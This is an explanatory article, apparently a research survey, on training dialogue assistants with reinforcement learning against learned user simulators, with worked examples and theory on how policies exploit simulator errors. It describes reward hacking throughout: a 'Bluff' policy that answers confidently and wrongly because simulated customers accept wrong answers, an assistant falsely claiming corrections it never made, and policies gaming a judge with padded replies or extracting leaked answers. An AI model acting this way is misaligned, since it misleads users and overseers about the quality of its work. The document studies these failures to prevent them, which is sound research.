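# Preventing dialogue policies from exploiting errors in learned user simulators

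## What is a learned user simulator, and why train an assistant against one?

A user simulator is a model that produces the user's side of a conversation. Developers use simulators to test conversational software and, increasingly, to train it. In training, the assistant holds many thousands of conversations with the simulated user, a scoring procedure rates each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring conversations more likely. A learned simulator gets its behaviour from data, usually recorded human conversations, rather than from hand-written rules. The idea dates from research on spoken dialogue systems in the late 1990s and has since spread to general-purpose assistants built on large language models. No simulator behaves exactly like a person, so an assistant can earn a high score through behaviour that works only on the simulator.

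### Dialogue as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. To apply it to conversation, researchers treat dialogue as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of repeated decision-making. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006, *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*).

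For a present-day assistant the state is the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message, and the action is the assistant's next reply. The user supplies the transition, because whatever the user writes back creates the next state. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe the user in just this way, as the environment's transition function. In symbols, with $u$ for user messages and $a$ for assistant replies:

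$$s_t=(u_1,a_1,\dots,u_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad u_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the dialogue policy, which has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and maps the conversation so far to a distribution over the assistant's next replies. $P$ is the user. Nobody can write down $P$ for real people, so training uses a simulator $\hat P$ instead. The user also has a goal that the assistant cannot see. Suh and colleagues give their simulator a short statement of intent, such as rewriting a text concisely, and withhold it from the assistant, which has to infer the goal from the messages.

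A customer who wants to swap size 6 shoes for a size 7 might start by writing that the shoes don't fit. The assistant could ask for the order number, offer a refund, or ask whether the shoes are too small or too big. The customer would answer each of these differently, and each leads to a different state. A rollout is all or part of a conversation that the policy and the simulator generate together.

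Suppose the policy produces three rollouts from this opening, and we score them with a rule dialogue researchers have used since the 2000s: 20 points for a successful conversation, minus one point per turn. The first rollout completes the exchange in three turns and scores 17. The second takes five turns and scores 15. In the third, the assistant sends the wrong size after four turns and scores −4. Individual replies aren't marked right or wrong, so the algorithm has to learn by comparing the rollouts' scores. Suh and colleagues do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization, as does *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In its basic form, the method subtracts the group's average score (here 9.3) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (9.5), which gives about +0.81, +0.60 and −1.41. Training then makes the replies in the first two rollouts more probable and those in the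 third less so, and the cycle repeats with new rollouts.

Training the assistant to copy good conversations would be simpler, but it limits how well the assistant can perform. A recorded corpus may label which dialogues succeeded, but, as Schatzmann and colleagues point out in their survey, it doesn't show which action was best at each point. An assistant trained this way learns the strategy the old system used most often, which may not be a good one.

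### What happens next, and what counts as good

Two separate components shape what the policy learns, and either can be wrong. The simulator determines what happens next. A judge, or some simpler check of the task, determines what counts as good. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, write the training objective in a form that shows where each one enters. Slightly simplified, it is

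$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_{\theta,\hat\phi}}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a whole conversation. The simulator, with parameters $\hat\phi$ that stay frozen, affects which conversations occur. The reward $R$ affects how much each one is worth.

In the shoe exchange, a simulator error would be a customer who gives the order number as soon as the assistant asks, when many real customers would have to search for it or give up. A judge error would be giving full marks to a reply that confirms an exchange the assistant never entered in the shop's system. Fixing one error doesn't fix the other. Even with a perfect check that the right shoes left the warehouse, the policy would still be practising on customers who are easier to deal with than real ones.

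Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, call the first kind of difficulty an environment design problem and the second a reward model problem, and they note that the simulator need not be the model that scores the result. In practice, arrangements differ:

- In UserRL, a set of training environments from Salesforce, a language model plays the user while fixed rules check whether the assistant has completed the task.
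- Suh and colleagues use two language models as judges. Each rates the finished conversation from 0 to 10, with the user's hidden intent in view, and the reward is the average. For one of their later evaluations they switched to three different judges, because a policy can overfit to the biases of the judges that trained it.
- *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares an external judge with a reward that comes from the simulator itself, in the form of a first-person assessment of each reply.

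That last option requires one less component, but errors in a single model can then distort both the conversation and its score.

### From agendas to user language models

The earliest statistical simulator, from 1997, predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone. It had no goal and no memory, so it behaved incoherently over a whole conversation. The agenda-based simulator replaced it in most dialogue research. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) used one to train a tourist-information system. The simulator first draws a random goal, such as finding the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. It turns the goal into a stack of things to say and takes items off the top. If the system offers a wine bar and asks about price, the simulator puts a correction on top of the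 stack, above the answer about price, so the simulated user insists on beer first and mentions the price a turn later.

The team set the probabilities in this program by hand, so it was not a learned simulator. According to *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025), an agenda-based simulator is transparent, but someone has to know the domain well enough to write its interaction model.

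Neural simulators of the 2010s learned their behaviour from recorded conversations. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on 1,609 conversations between people and a restaurant-finding system (*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, 2018). It produced sentences, whereas most earlier simulators had produced only codes such as "inform, area, north". Such models were hard to interpret and needed a lot of data, and each still covered only one narrow task.

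Large language models removed this narrowness. A prompted simulator is a general-purpose model instructed to act as a user, with no training on user turns. Lin and Tomlin describe the usual prompt as a goal, such as exchanging shoes, plus a manner of behaving, such as being concise. Suh and colleagues call this the most common approach, and it is common because it needs no human data and takes only an afternoon to set up. But the underlying model has been trained extensively as a helpful assistant, which affects how it plays a user. In Lin and Tomlin's example, a model playing a beginner in linear algebra understood any explanation at once and could go on to prove graduate-level results.

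The fourth type is the fine-tuned simulator, a language model trained on what real users wrote. The best-known example is UserLM, which Naous, Laban and colleagues introduced in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026). They trained it on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The model learns to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, with the assistant's messages as context. Each conversation comes with a machine-written summary of what the user wanted, so that researchers can later steer the simulator towards a task. The team kept each user's conversations in a single split, so no test user appeared in the training data. A special marker after the last assistant turn teaches the model when to end the conversation.

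The 8-billion-parameter UserLM behaved more like real users than prompted models did on most of the tests. On a 100-point measure of whether a simulator ends conversations where the real user did, it scored 63.5 and GPT-4o scored 1.4. It stayed in the user's role in 94% of trials in which the assistant tried to hand the question back, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. On 65 mathematics and coding tasks, the same GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did.

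That drop by itself shows only that UserLM is harder to deal with, since no people attempted those 65 tasks. Phan and colleagues compared simulators with real users on a different test, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. A fixed GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82% to 84% when three leading commercial models played the user, so the problem persists with newer and stronger assistant models. With simulators trained for the job, the success rate was always within about 10 points of the rate with real users. Their own simulator, MIMESIS, adds to the UserLM recipe by training on users' reports of what they were thinking as they typed and by practising 13 awkward habits that the team found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements or not answering a clarifying question.

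### Why not use real people, or the recordings themselves?

Reinforcement learning needs many dialogues. The 2007 tourist-information system trained on 60,000 simulated dialogues, and its performance levelled off after roughly 25,000. When the same team tested the system with people, 40 volunteers completed 160 dialogues. At four dialogues each, 25,000 would have taken more than 6,000 volunteers for a single training run of a small system. Developers rarely train only once, and Kreyssig and colleagues note that a team would have to recruit new users for every policy it trained, which makes trying different settings prohibitively expensive.

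Training with real users also gives them a bad assistant at first, because a policy is close to useless early in training. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* that such a policy discourages people from using the system at all, which slows learning further. Suh and colleagues add that exposing people to undertrained models is a safety risk.

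Recorded conversations are cheap by comparison, and companies have plenty of them. The trouble is that a recording holds the user's answer to the reply the old assistant gave, and to no other. Suppose every agent in the shop's logs asked for an order number. A new policy tries offering to find the order by email address instead. Would customers find that easier, or would they worry about privacy? The logs are silent. The simplest way to estimate how a user will respond makes the gap visible:

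$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\text{count}(s,a,s')}{\text{count}(s,a)}$$

This is the number of times action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$, divided by the number of times anyone took $a$ in $s$. For a reply nobody has tried, it is zero divided by zero. More logs of the same kind don't help much, because there are so many possible conversations. Schatzmann and colleagues' survey cites a dialogue system with around $10^{87}$ possible states at a time when annotated collections held about a thousand dialogues. Developers can still train on logs one turn at a time, by taking a recorded conversation, generating a new reply and having a judge score it, but they can't follow the conversation past that reply.

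A simulator can answer the email offer as readily as the request for an order number. But it answers the offer by generalising from other conversations, and its output doesn't show which of the two answers is supported by data.

### The same problem in robotics

Researchers who work on robots and other control tasks call this situation offline reinforcement learning. The learner has a fixed dataset and no further contact with the real environment. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines offline model-based reinforcement learning as fitting a model of the environment to the dataset, then training the policy on experience that the model generates. If the reward function is unknown, the developer learns that from data too. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) follows this procedure exactly. It fits a model of a robot's movements to recorded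 data, freezes the model, and trains the controller without using the physical robot.

Each part of the robot example has a counterpart in dialogue. WildChat is the dataset, UserLM is the learned model of the environment, a language-model judge is the learned reward, and the assistant is the policy. The main hazard is also the same, namely distribution shift. *RENEW* (2026) explains that in offline learning generally, the new policy may reach states or take actions that the dataset covers poorly, and the errors compound because there is no way to collect corrective data. The main version of WildChat covers April 2023 to May 2024, and every assistant turn in it comes from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A simulator fitted to it has been trained only on people's reactions to those models, but a policy in training soon writes replies that neither of them would have written.

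The parallel has limits. A prompted simulator was never fitted to a dataset of user behaviour, so its errors come more from its training as an assistant than from gaps in logged data. Some dialogue systems also mix in real conversations during training, as Deep Dyna-Q did in 2018, so they are not strictly offline.

### Missing data and human variety

A simulator's prediction of the user's next message can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. For example, if no agent in the logs ever offered to search by email address, any prediction of the user's response is a guess, and equally good simulators might predict different responses. Seeing how a few hundred real customers respond to the offer would resolve this uncertainty.

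The second reason is that people differ. Suppose the assistant asks whether the customer wants a refund or an exchange, and the logs contain ten thousand answers, 60% for the exchange and 40% for the refund. Even with all the data the simulator could need, the next customer's answer is still unpredictable. A good simulator should reproduce that split, and always choosing the exchange because it is more likely would make the simulator worse.

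Prompted simulators tend to vary too little. Suh and colleagues describe role-playing models as close to deterministic, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. UserLM is closer to real users. By Naous and colleagues' measure, 94.6% of the distinct words in its opening messages were unique to one message, compared with 94.0% for real users and 74.4% for GPT-4o. A simulated customer who gives nearly the same answer every time can seem well understood, but the sameness may only reflect how the underlying model writes.

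## Why would training push an assistant towards a simulator's mistakes?

A reply that succeeds only because the simulator mispredicts how people respond can earn as much reward as one that would help a real user, and training then reinforces both.

### Ask or Bluff

Suppose customers send an online shop vague requests, and the assistant can open in one of two ways. It can Ask, meaning that it puts a clarifying question first, or it can Bluff, meaning that it answers confidently at once. Ask succeeds 70% of the time with simulated and real customers alike. Bluff produces the right answer 40% of the time. All customers accept a right answer. A simulated customer also accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.6, and a real customer does so with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 if the customer accepts and 0 otherwise. Bluff's acceptance rates are then

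$$\text{simulated: }0.4+0.6\times 0.6=0.76\qquad\text{real: }0.4+0.6\times 0.1=0.46$$

| | Simulated reward | Real acceptance | Real customers helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bluff | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

If the policy bluffs with probability $p$, its expected simulated reward is $0.70+0.06p$, which rises with $p$, so training raises $p$ towards 1. With real customers the expected reward would be $0.70-0.24p$, and training would lower $p$. As the policy goes from bluffing in 10% of conversations to bluffing in all of them, its simulated score rises from 0.706 to 0.76, and the training curve shows steady progress. Over the same period, the share of real customers it would help falls from 67% to 40%, which the training curve doesn't show.

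The assistant can learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes without recognising that it is talking to a simulator. In 100 Bluff conversations, the simulated customer accepts 76 answers, 36 of them wrong, and the algorithm makes the replies in all 76 conversations more likely. Basic Group Relative Policy Optimization also gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so it rewards any bad steps in a successful conversation along with the good ones. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system for training tool-using assistants, adds a turn-by-turn correction for this reason.

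A simulator error affects which policy training chooses only if it changes the order of the options. A simulator that overrates every option by the same amount therefore leads to the same policy as a perfect one. Bluff overtakes Ask only if simulated customers accept more than half of all wrong answers, because $0.4+0.6q>0.7$ requires $q>0.5$. A simulator that accepted 45% of them would be far too lenient, but training would still settle on Ask.

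The direction of the error in this example is an assumption too. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes prompted simulators as sycophantic, and illustrates this with a simulated user who accepts a badly flawed edit and compliments the assistant on it. But *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found the reverse in a GPT-based simulator. Huang took real conversations from WildChat and compared the user's actual next message with simulated ones written from the same point. In cases where a language-model judge considered the assistant's position incorrect, the simulator disputed it 58% of the time and real users 12% if the assistant had endorsed the user's own view. If the assistant had challenged the user, the figures were 49% and 24%. Huang did not plan this split in advance, and it depends on the language model's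 judgment of what is correct. Still, the gap is large enough that developers need to check each simulator rather than assume it is lenient.

### Why selection favours overrated behaviour

Bluff is a single error, but a real simulator has errors of many sizes in both directions. These errors don't cancel out, as they would if training sampled behaviour at random, because training selects for high scores.

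Suppose 100 policies are equally good with real users, but the simulator misjudges each one's score by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The developer keeps the policy with the highest simulated score. The table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an average gap of about 5.015 between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. By symmetry, the highest is on average about 2.51 above the mean, and $2.51\times0.05\approx0.125$. The chosen policy therefore scores about 0.125 higher than it should, on average, even though the simulator's errors average zero. With ten policies, the figure would be 0.077.

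Decision analysts know this as the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The curse is weaker when the options really do differ, a pattern that survives in the recalculated figures of Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. A formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, shows how much weaker. Leaving out any error that all the options share, it is

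$$\text{expected overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. For 100 equally good policies, $h^2=0$ and the result is the 0.125 above. If the policies' true quality also varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, half the variance would be real and the overstatement would fall to about 0.089.

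Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version whenever it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final version's score on that set exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. More questions reduced this gap because it came from having too few. Running more simulated conversations doesn't correct a simulator's errors, though. Bluff still scores 0.76 after a million conversations, because the extra ones only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise.

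The figure of 0.125 is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes a choice among 100 finished policies with independent errors. Training makes thousands of small comparisons between rollouts, and each update starts from the result of the last. Similar policies share many of their errors, which weakens the effect, but training can also search through far more than 100 kinds of behaviour and moves towards higher scores, which strengthens it.

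Errors that overrate a reply also persist in training longer than errors that underrate one. If the simulator underrates a good reply, the policy tries it, scores badly and stops using it. The policy loses a good reply, but the error no longer appears in the training conversations. If the simulator overrates a bad reply, the policy uses it more and more.

This is why a simulator's average accuracy understates the danger. At the start of training in the shop example, the assistant bluffs in 10% of conversations and is wrong in 6%. In those 6%, the simulated customer's probability of accepting is 50 points too high. Everywhere else the simulator is exactly right, so its average error is 3 points. By the end of training, the assistant bluffs every time and is wrong in 60% of conversations, so the average error is 30 points, even though the simulator hasn't changed. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach,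 Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains that, with learned models in general, an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model errs, or may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Researchers call the underlying problem objective mismatch. As *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, developers fit the model to make the recorded data likely, but then use it to find a policy with a high return.

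Exploitation is not inevitable. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a paper on planning with a learned model, reports that the model's predicted returns stayed close to the policy's actual returns on a simulated two-link pendulum. This is probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

### When the policy leaves the data behind

The rise from 3 points to 30 is distribution shift, which the policy caused by changing. Such a shift can also hide improvements. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that developers steer with labels, such as "this user ends up buying something", which an annotator adds after reading the whole conversation. In one example, an assistant recommends one of two items. Real users buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The assistant in the logs recommended each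 equally often, so half of the logged conversations carry the label "purchase". A new assistant that always recommends the better item has a true success rate of 80%, but a simulator that draws its labels at the logged rate still gives a rate of 50%. The error arises because the label depends partly on what the old assistant did, while the simulator uses it as if it described only the user.

This bias doesn't affect every fine-tuned simulator, because removing the labels removes it. Summaries of what a user wanted, like those UserLM uses, may contain a milder form of it if the old assistant's suggestions influenced what the user seemed to want.

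### How large can the gap get?

Wang and colleagues, who also trained editing and mathematics assistants against simulated users, prove a limit on the sim-to-real gap. In the notation used above for real and simulated users, it reads

$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

$$\delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\big\lVert P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)-\hat P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)\big\rVert_1\Big]$$

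The left side contains the policy's expected total rewards with real and with simulated users. $H$ is the number of turns, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward possible in a single turn. The simulator's error at turn $i$, $\delta_i$, is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next message, averaged over conversations between this policy and real users. It lies between 0 and 2. In the shop example, where the customer can only accept or reject, the error after a wrong answer is $|0.1-0.6|+|0.9-0.4|=1$.

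The proof bounds the distance $\Delta_t$ between the distributions of real and simulated conversations at turn $t$. This distance starts at zero. Each turn adds at most the simulator's new error $\delta_t$, because passing two distributions through the same simulator never moves them further apart. So $\Delta_{t+1}\le\Delta_t+\delta_t$, and the expected rewards at turn $t$ differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t+\delta_t)$. Summing these bounds over the conversation counts the error at turn $i$ once for that turn and once for every later turn, or $H-i$ times in total.

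If $\delta=0.1$ at every turn, the gap is at most $0.1\times(5+4+3+2+1)R_{\max}=1.5R_{\max}$ for a five-turn conversation and $5.5R_{\max}$ for a ten-turn one. As a share of the highest possible total reward, the limit rises from 30% to 55%. This is one reason to keep simulated conversations short.

A companion theorem applies the same reasoning to a change of policy. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the average distance between the new policy's replies and those of the assistant that produced the logs, measured at turn $i$ of the logged conversations. The two policies' expected rewards then differ by at most $R_{\max}\sum_i(H-i)\varepsilon_i$. Wang and colleagues use this theorem to argue against training on recorded conversations one turn at a time, since the assistant never faces the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. The argument is sensible, but the theorem supports it only loosely, because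 it limits improvements in performance as well as losses.

The claim that errors compound quadratically with length also assumes a reward at every turn. Some training does work that way, as in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, where the reward is the average of the ratings for each turn. But many projects, including Wang and colleagues' own experiments, score a conversation only once, at the end. Ahmed and Khalil (2026) prove a bound for that case in *Memphis*, a test in which a language model simulates two workers and the shops of Cairo while the assistant under test manages the workers. With a single final score between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the gap is at most $R_{\max}$ times the plain sum of the errors, where each error is half of Wang and colleagues' distance. The same simulator error of 0.1 then allows a gap of $0.25R_{\max}$ over five turns and $0.5R_{\max}$ over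 ten, so the bound grows linearly. Bluff reaches this limit exactly. The customer's reaction is off by 0.5 in 60% of conversations, which gives 0.30, the difference between 0.76 and 0.46.

The true gap is usually smaller than the limit, and it can be zero. For example, a simulator might accept and reject exactly when real users do but phrase everything differently. Its rewards could be perfect while $\delta$ came close to 2, because hardly any message would match word for word. At $\delta=2$ the five-turn limit is $30R_{\max}$, three times the largest possible gap. For free text, a useful version of the limit would have to compare users' actions, such as accepting, objecting or leaving, and ignore their wording.

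Two further limits matter more for training. The theorem concerns one fixed policy, so it doesn't predict which policy training will choose or whether that policy will do better in simulation than with real users. And $\delta$ depends on conversations between that policy and real users, which the training logs don't contain. A developer who collected those conversations could count how many succeeded without using the theorem. Ahmed and Khalil don't estimate their simulator's errors either. Their closest measure is how often the simulation's log entries named only businesses that the workers or the assistant had dealt with in a real trial. This was true of 67% to 75% of the entries that named any business, and Ahmed and Khalil consider even these figures too favourable.

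### Four failures that look alike

If the simulated score rises during training but real users are no better off, bluffing is one explanation. Three other failures produce the same results, and each needs a different fix.

| Failure | What went wrong | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator exploitation | The policy relies on a reaction that real users don't have | Real and simulated users react differently to the learned behaviour at the same point in a conversation |
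| Failure to transfer | The policy learned something sound that real conversations seldom call for | Real and simulated users react alike, but the situation rarely comes up with real users |
| Gaming of the judge | The judge overrates what the policy does | People, or a different judge, give the same transcripts lower scores |
| Wrong reward | The simulator is faithful and the scoring works as designed, but the reward measures the wrong thing | Real users produce the same high reward, while a separate measure of benefit stays flat or falls |

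Exploitation and failure to transfer are the hardest failures to tell apart. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) warned that a policy overfitted to one simulator may do badly with another simulator or with people, an observation it traced back to 2005. Either failure could explain such a drop. Either could also explain a result from Suh and colleagues, whose assistant earned more reward from a role-playing simulator during training but beat the untrained assistant in only about 51% of comparisons by real people. To tell which failure occurred, a developer has to look at particular behaviour. One test is to stop the policy from bluffing. The simulated score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 and real acceptance would rise from 0.46 to 0.70, a pattern that failure to transfer does not produce. Another test is to show real and simulated users the same conversation up to the bluff and compare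 what they write next, much as Huang did with recorded conversations.

It is easier to detect when a model games the judge, because another judge can rescore the existing transcripts without the simulator. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a case in which the model being trained was itself meant to imitate people, and a small Qwen model was the judge. The trained model learned to raise its score with very long replies, needless repetition and several alternative lines in brackets. Adding a reward based on length led to new tricks. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was not used in training.

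The reward can be wrong even if the simulator is perfect. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes a behavioural gap, where simulated users act differently from people, from an evaluative gap, where automatic scores disagree with people's experience of the same service. The shop example has both. Of the 36-point difference between Bluff's simulated score and the help it gives, 30 points come from the simulator and 6 come from rewarding acceptance rather than help.

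Bluffing could easily score well with real users too. The real users in Huang's data did not object to most incorrect positions. If real customers accepted 80% of wrong answers, a faithful simulator would do the same, and Bluff would score $0.4+0.6\times0.8=0.88$. Making the simulator more realistic would then increase the reward for bluffing. Rewarding correct answers rather than accepted ones would fix this, because Bluff would score 0.40 with any simulator.

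Checking the outcome doesn't remove every simulator error, however. *LOGIGEN* compares the shop's final database with the correct one, so the assistant has no judge to fool, but the paper warns that an assistant can still learn phrasing that gets extra hints from the simulated user. *ARGUS* (2026) documents conversations in which the database ends up correct only after the simulated user has taken a shortcut, such as breaking the rules on what to disclose and when. In the worst pairing of simulator and language model it tested, the task-success measure had a false positive rate of 64.7%.

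## Have dialogue policies been caught exploiting simulated users?

In several experiments, assistants made gains that depended on the simulator they were trained with. Researchers have rarely identified which simulator error the assistant was relying on. The clearest transcripts of an assistant misleading simulated users show tactics that might also work on real people.

### The errors available to exploit

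*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026) contains the fullest catalogue of simulator errors. The researchers recruited 451 people to play customers on τ-bench, where an assistant handles airline and shop requests by looking up and changing records. For each of 165 tasks, three people read instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with an assistant built on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same assistant, so differences in the results come from the users.

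To compare habits, they counted how often people and simulators did a particular thing and scored the match as

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate. For example, GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. The researchers combined these scores with two other measures, the assistant's success rate and the users' ratings of the conversation, into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM, the simulator fitted to WildChat, scored 62.0, well below most of the prompted models.

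The simulators' most obvious error is being too cooperative. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one shop task, a person returning an air purifier identified himself with only a name and postcode, wasn't sure which order it belonged to, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and finished in three. UserLM's tone wasn't cooperative, but its messages averaged 4.8 details such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. A policy trained on customers like these can ask for everything at once and never learn how to handle a partial answer.

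Simulated customers are also too alike. The index probably understates this, because it compares average rates. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of their messages, the simulator would get a perfect politeness score, although real customers range from courteous to rude. This uniformity lets a policy gain more from exploiting any other error, since a trick that works on one simulated customer will work on nearly all of them.

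A third error simulated users make is letting the assistant's mistakes pass. In an airline task, the assistant pulled up the wrong booking, and the person playing the customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o played the customer in the same task, it learned that the booking was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, not its trip from New York to Chicago, but it apologised and had the assistant add three bags to the booking anyway.

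Simulators also make the opposite mistake, challenging errors that real users accept. Phan and colleagues describe a recorded conversation in which an assistant told an English learner that it had corrected two missing commas, although it had added neither. The learner thanked it. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each wrote the learner's next message, all three challenged the correction. This is one hand-picked conversation, but the result is consistent with Huang's finding that a GPT-based simulator disputed wrong answers far more often than real users did.

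The three bags are also an example of goal drift, in which a simulated user stops pursuing the task in its instructions. UserLM sometimes drifted further and opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. An older neural simulator, built by Kreyssig and colleagues, could switch from wanting Eritrean food to wanting Spanish food without mentioning it, so the team sampled new sentences until one stated the new goal. A policy rewarded for the customer's satisfaction can exploit drift by steering customers towards whatever is easiest to do, but if the reward comes from checking the final booking records, bags on the wrong trip count against the policy.

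Finally, a simulated user can leak the solution. Some developers show it the right answer so that it can recognise when the assistant has reached it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, its prompt contains the reference answer to a mathematics problem or the finished version of a document. If the simulated user reveals part of this, the assistant can repeat it and get the reward without doing the task. Wang and colleagues report that prompted simulators do leak answers, but they don't say how often.

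Better instructions don't easily fix these errors. The τ-bench comparison tested GPT-5-mini with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated. On 50 tasks, its rate of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its rate of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and it showed less emotion than before. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Training can also overshoot. In a shop task about a customer who dislikes sharing personal information, the real person asked why the assistant needed a name and then gave it. The larger version of MIMESIS, a simulator that Phan and colleagues trained to show awkward human habits, refused to identify itself and asked for a transfer.

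### How much easier are simulated customers?

Overall, these errors make the assistant's job easier. The GPT-5.2 assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A task counted as completed if the final database matched the expected one, but people often disagreed with that check. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Since the same check was used for people and simulators, the comparison still shows that tasks were easier to complete with simulators by the benchmark's standard.

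Four of the 31 simulators were models fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour, and the assistant did worse with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism. For example, a simulated customer might forget the order number because the model lost track of its instructions.

Phan and colleagues reported a larger gap in October 2026, with success rates of 63.6% with real users and 82% to 84% with simulated ones, but the simulators may not account for all of it. Their assistant was GPT-5.5, yet its success rate with real users is identical to the earlier study's figure for GPT-5.2, and the human reference scores for behaviour also match the earlier study's after rounding. This suggests that Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human conversations, in which case the simulated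 users had a stronger assistant than the real users did. The earlier study's 14-point gap is the safer figure because that study used the same assistant throughout.

Neither comparison involved training a policy, and an easier simulator doesn't necessarily change what a policy learns. To show exploitation, researchers have to train a policy against the simulator and then test it with different users.

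### Training on one simulator and testing on another

Kreyssig and colleagues did this in 2018, with small restaurant-finding systems rather than large language models. They trained five policies on a hand-written agenda-based simulator and five on their own neural one. They then tested every policy on both. They also repeated the experiment with a quarter of the training. The average success rates were:

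| Training simulator | Training dialogues | Success with agenda simulator | Success with neural simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 1,000 | 98.4% | 42.3% |
| Agenda | 4,000 | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural | 1,000 | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Neural | 4,000 | 94.0% | 96.6% |

The fall from 99.5% to 45.5% may reflect a failure to transfer rather than exploitation. The agenda simulator sends codes that state exactly what the user means. The neural simulator writes sentences, and a rule-based parser turns them into codes, sometimes presumably the wrong ones. Policies trained on the agenda simulator had no practice with that parser's errors. If they had been learning to exploit the agenda simulator's mistakes, more training should have made them worse with the neural simulator, but they became slightly better.

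The policies trained on the neural simulator are a more likely case of exploitation. Between 1,000 and 4,000 dialogues, they gained 1.2 points with their own simulator but lost 3.3 points with the other one, and all five policies showed this decline. Kreyssig and colleagues conclude that the policies overfitted, and say this "could indicate" that a policy can learn to exploit the neural simulator's shortcomings. They didn't examine how the policies' behavior had changed, so any shortcoming the policies exploited remains unidentified.

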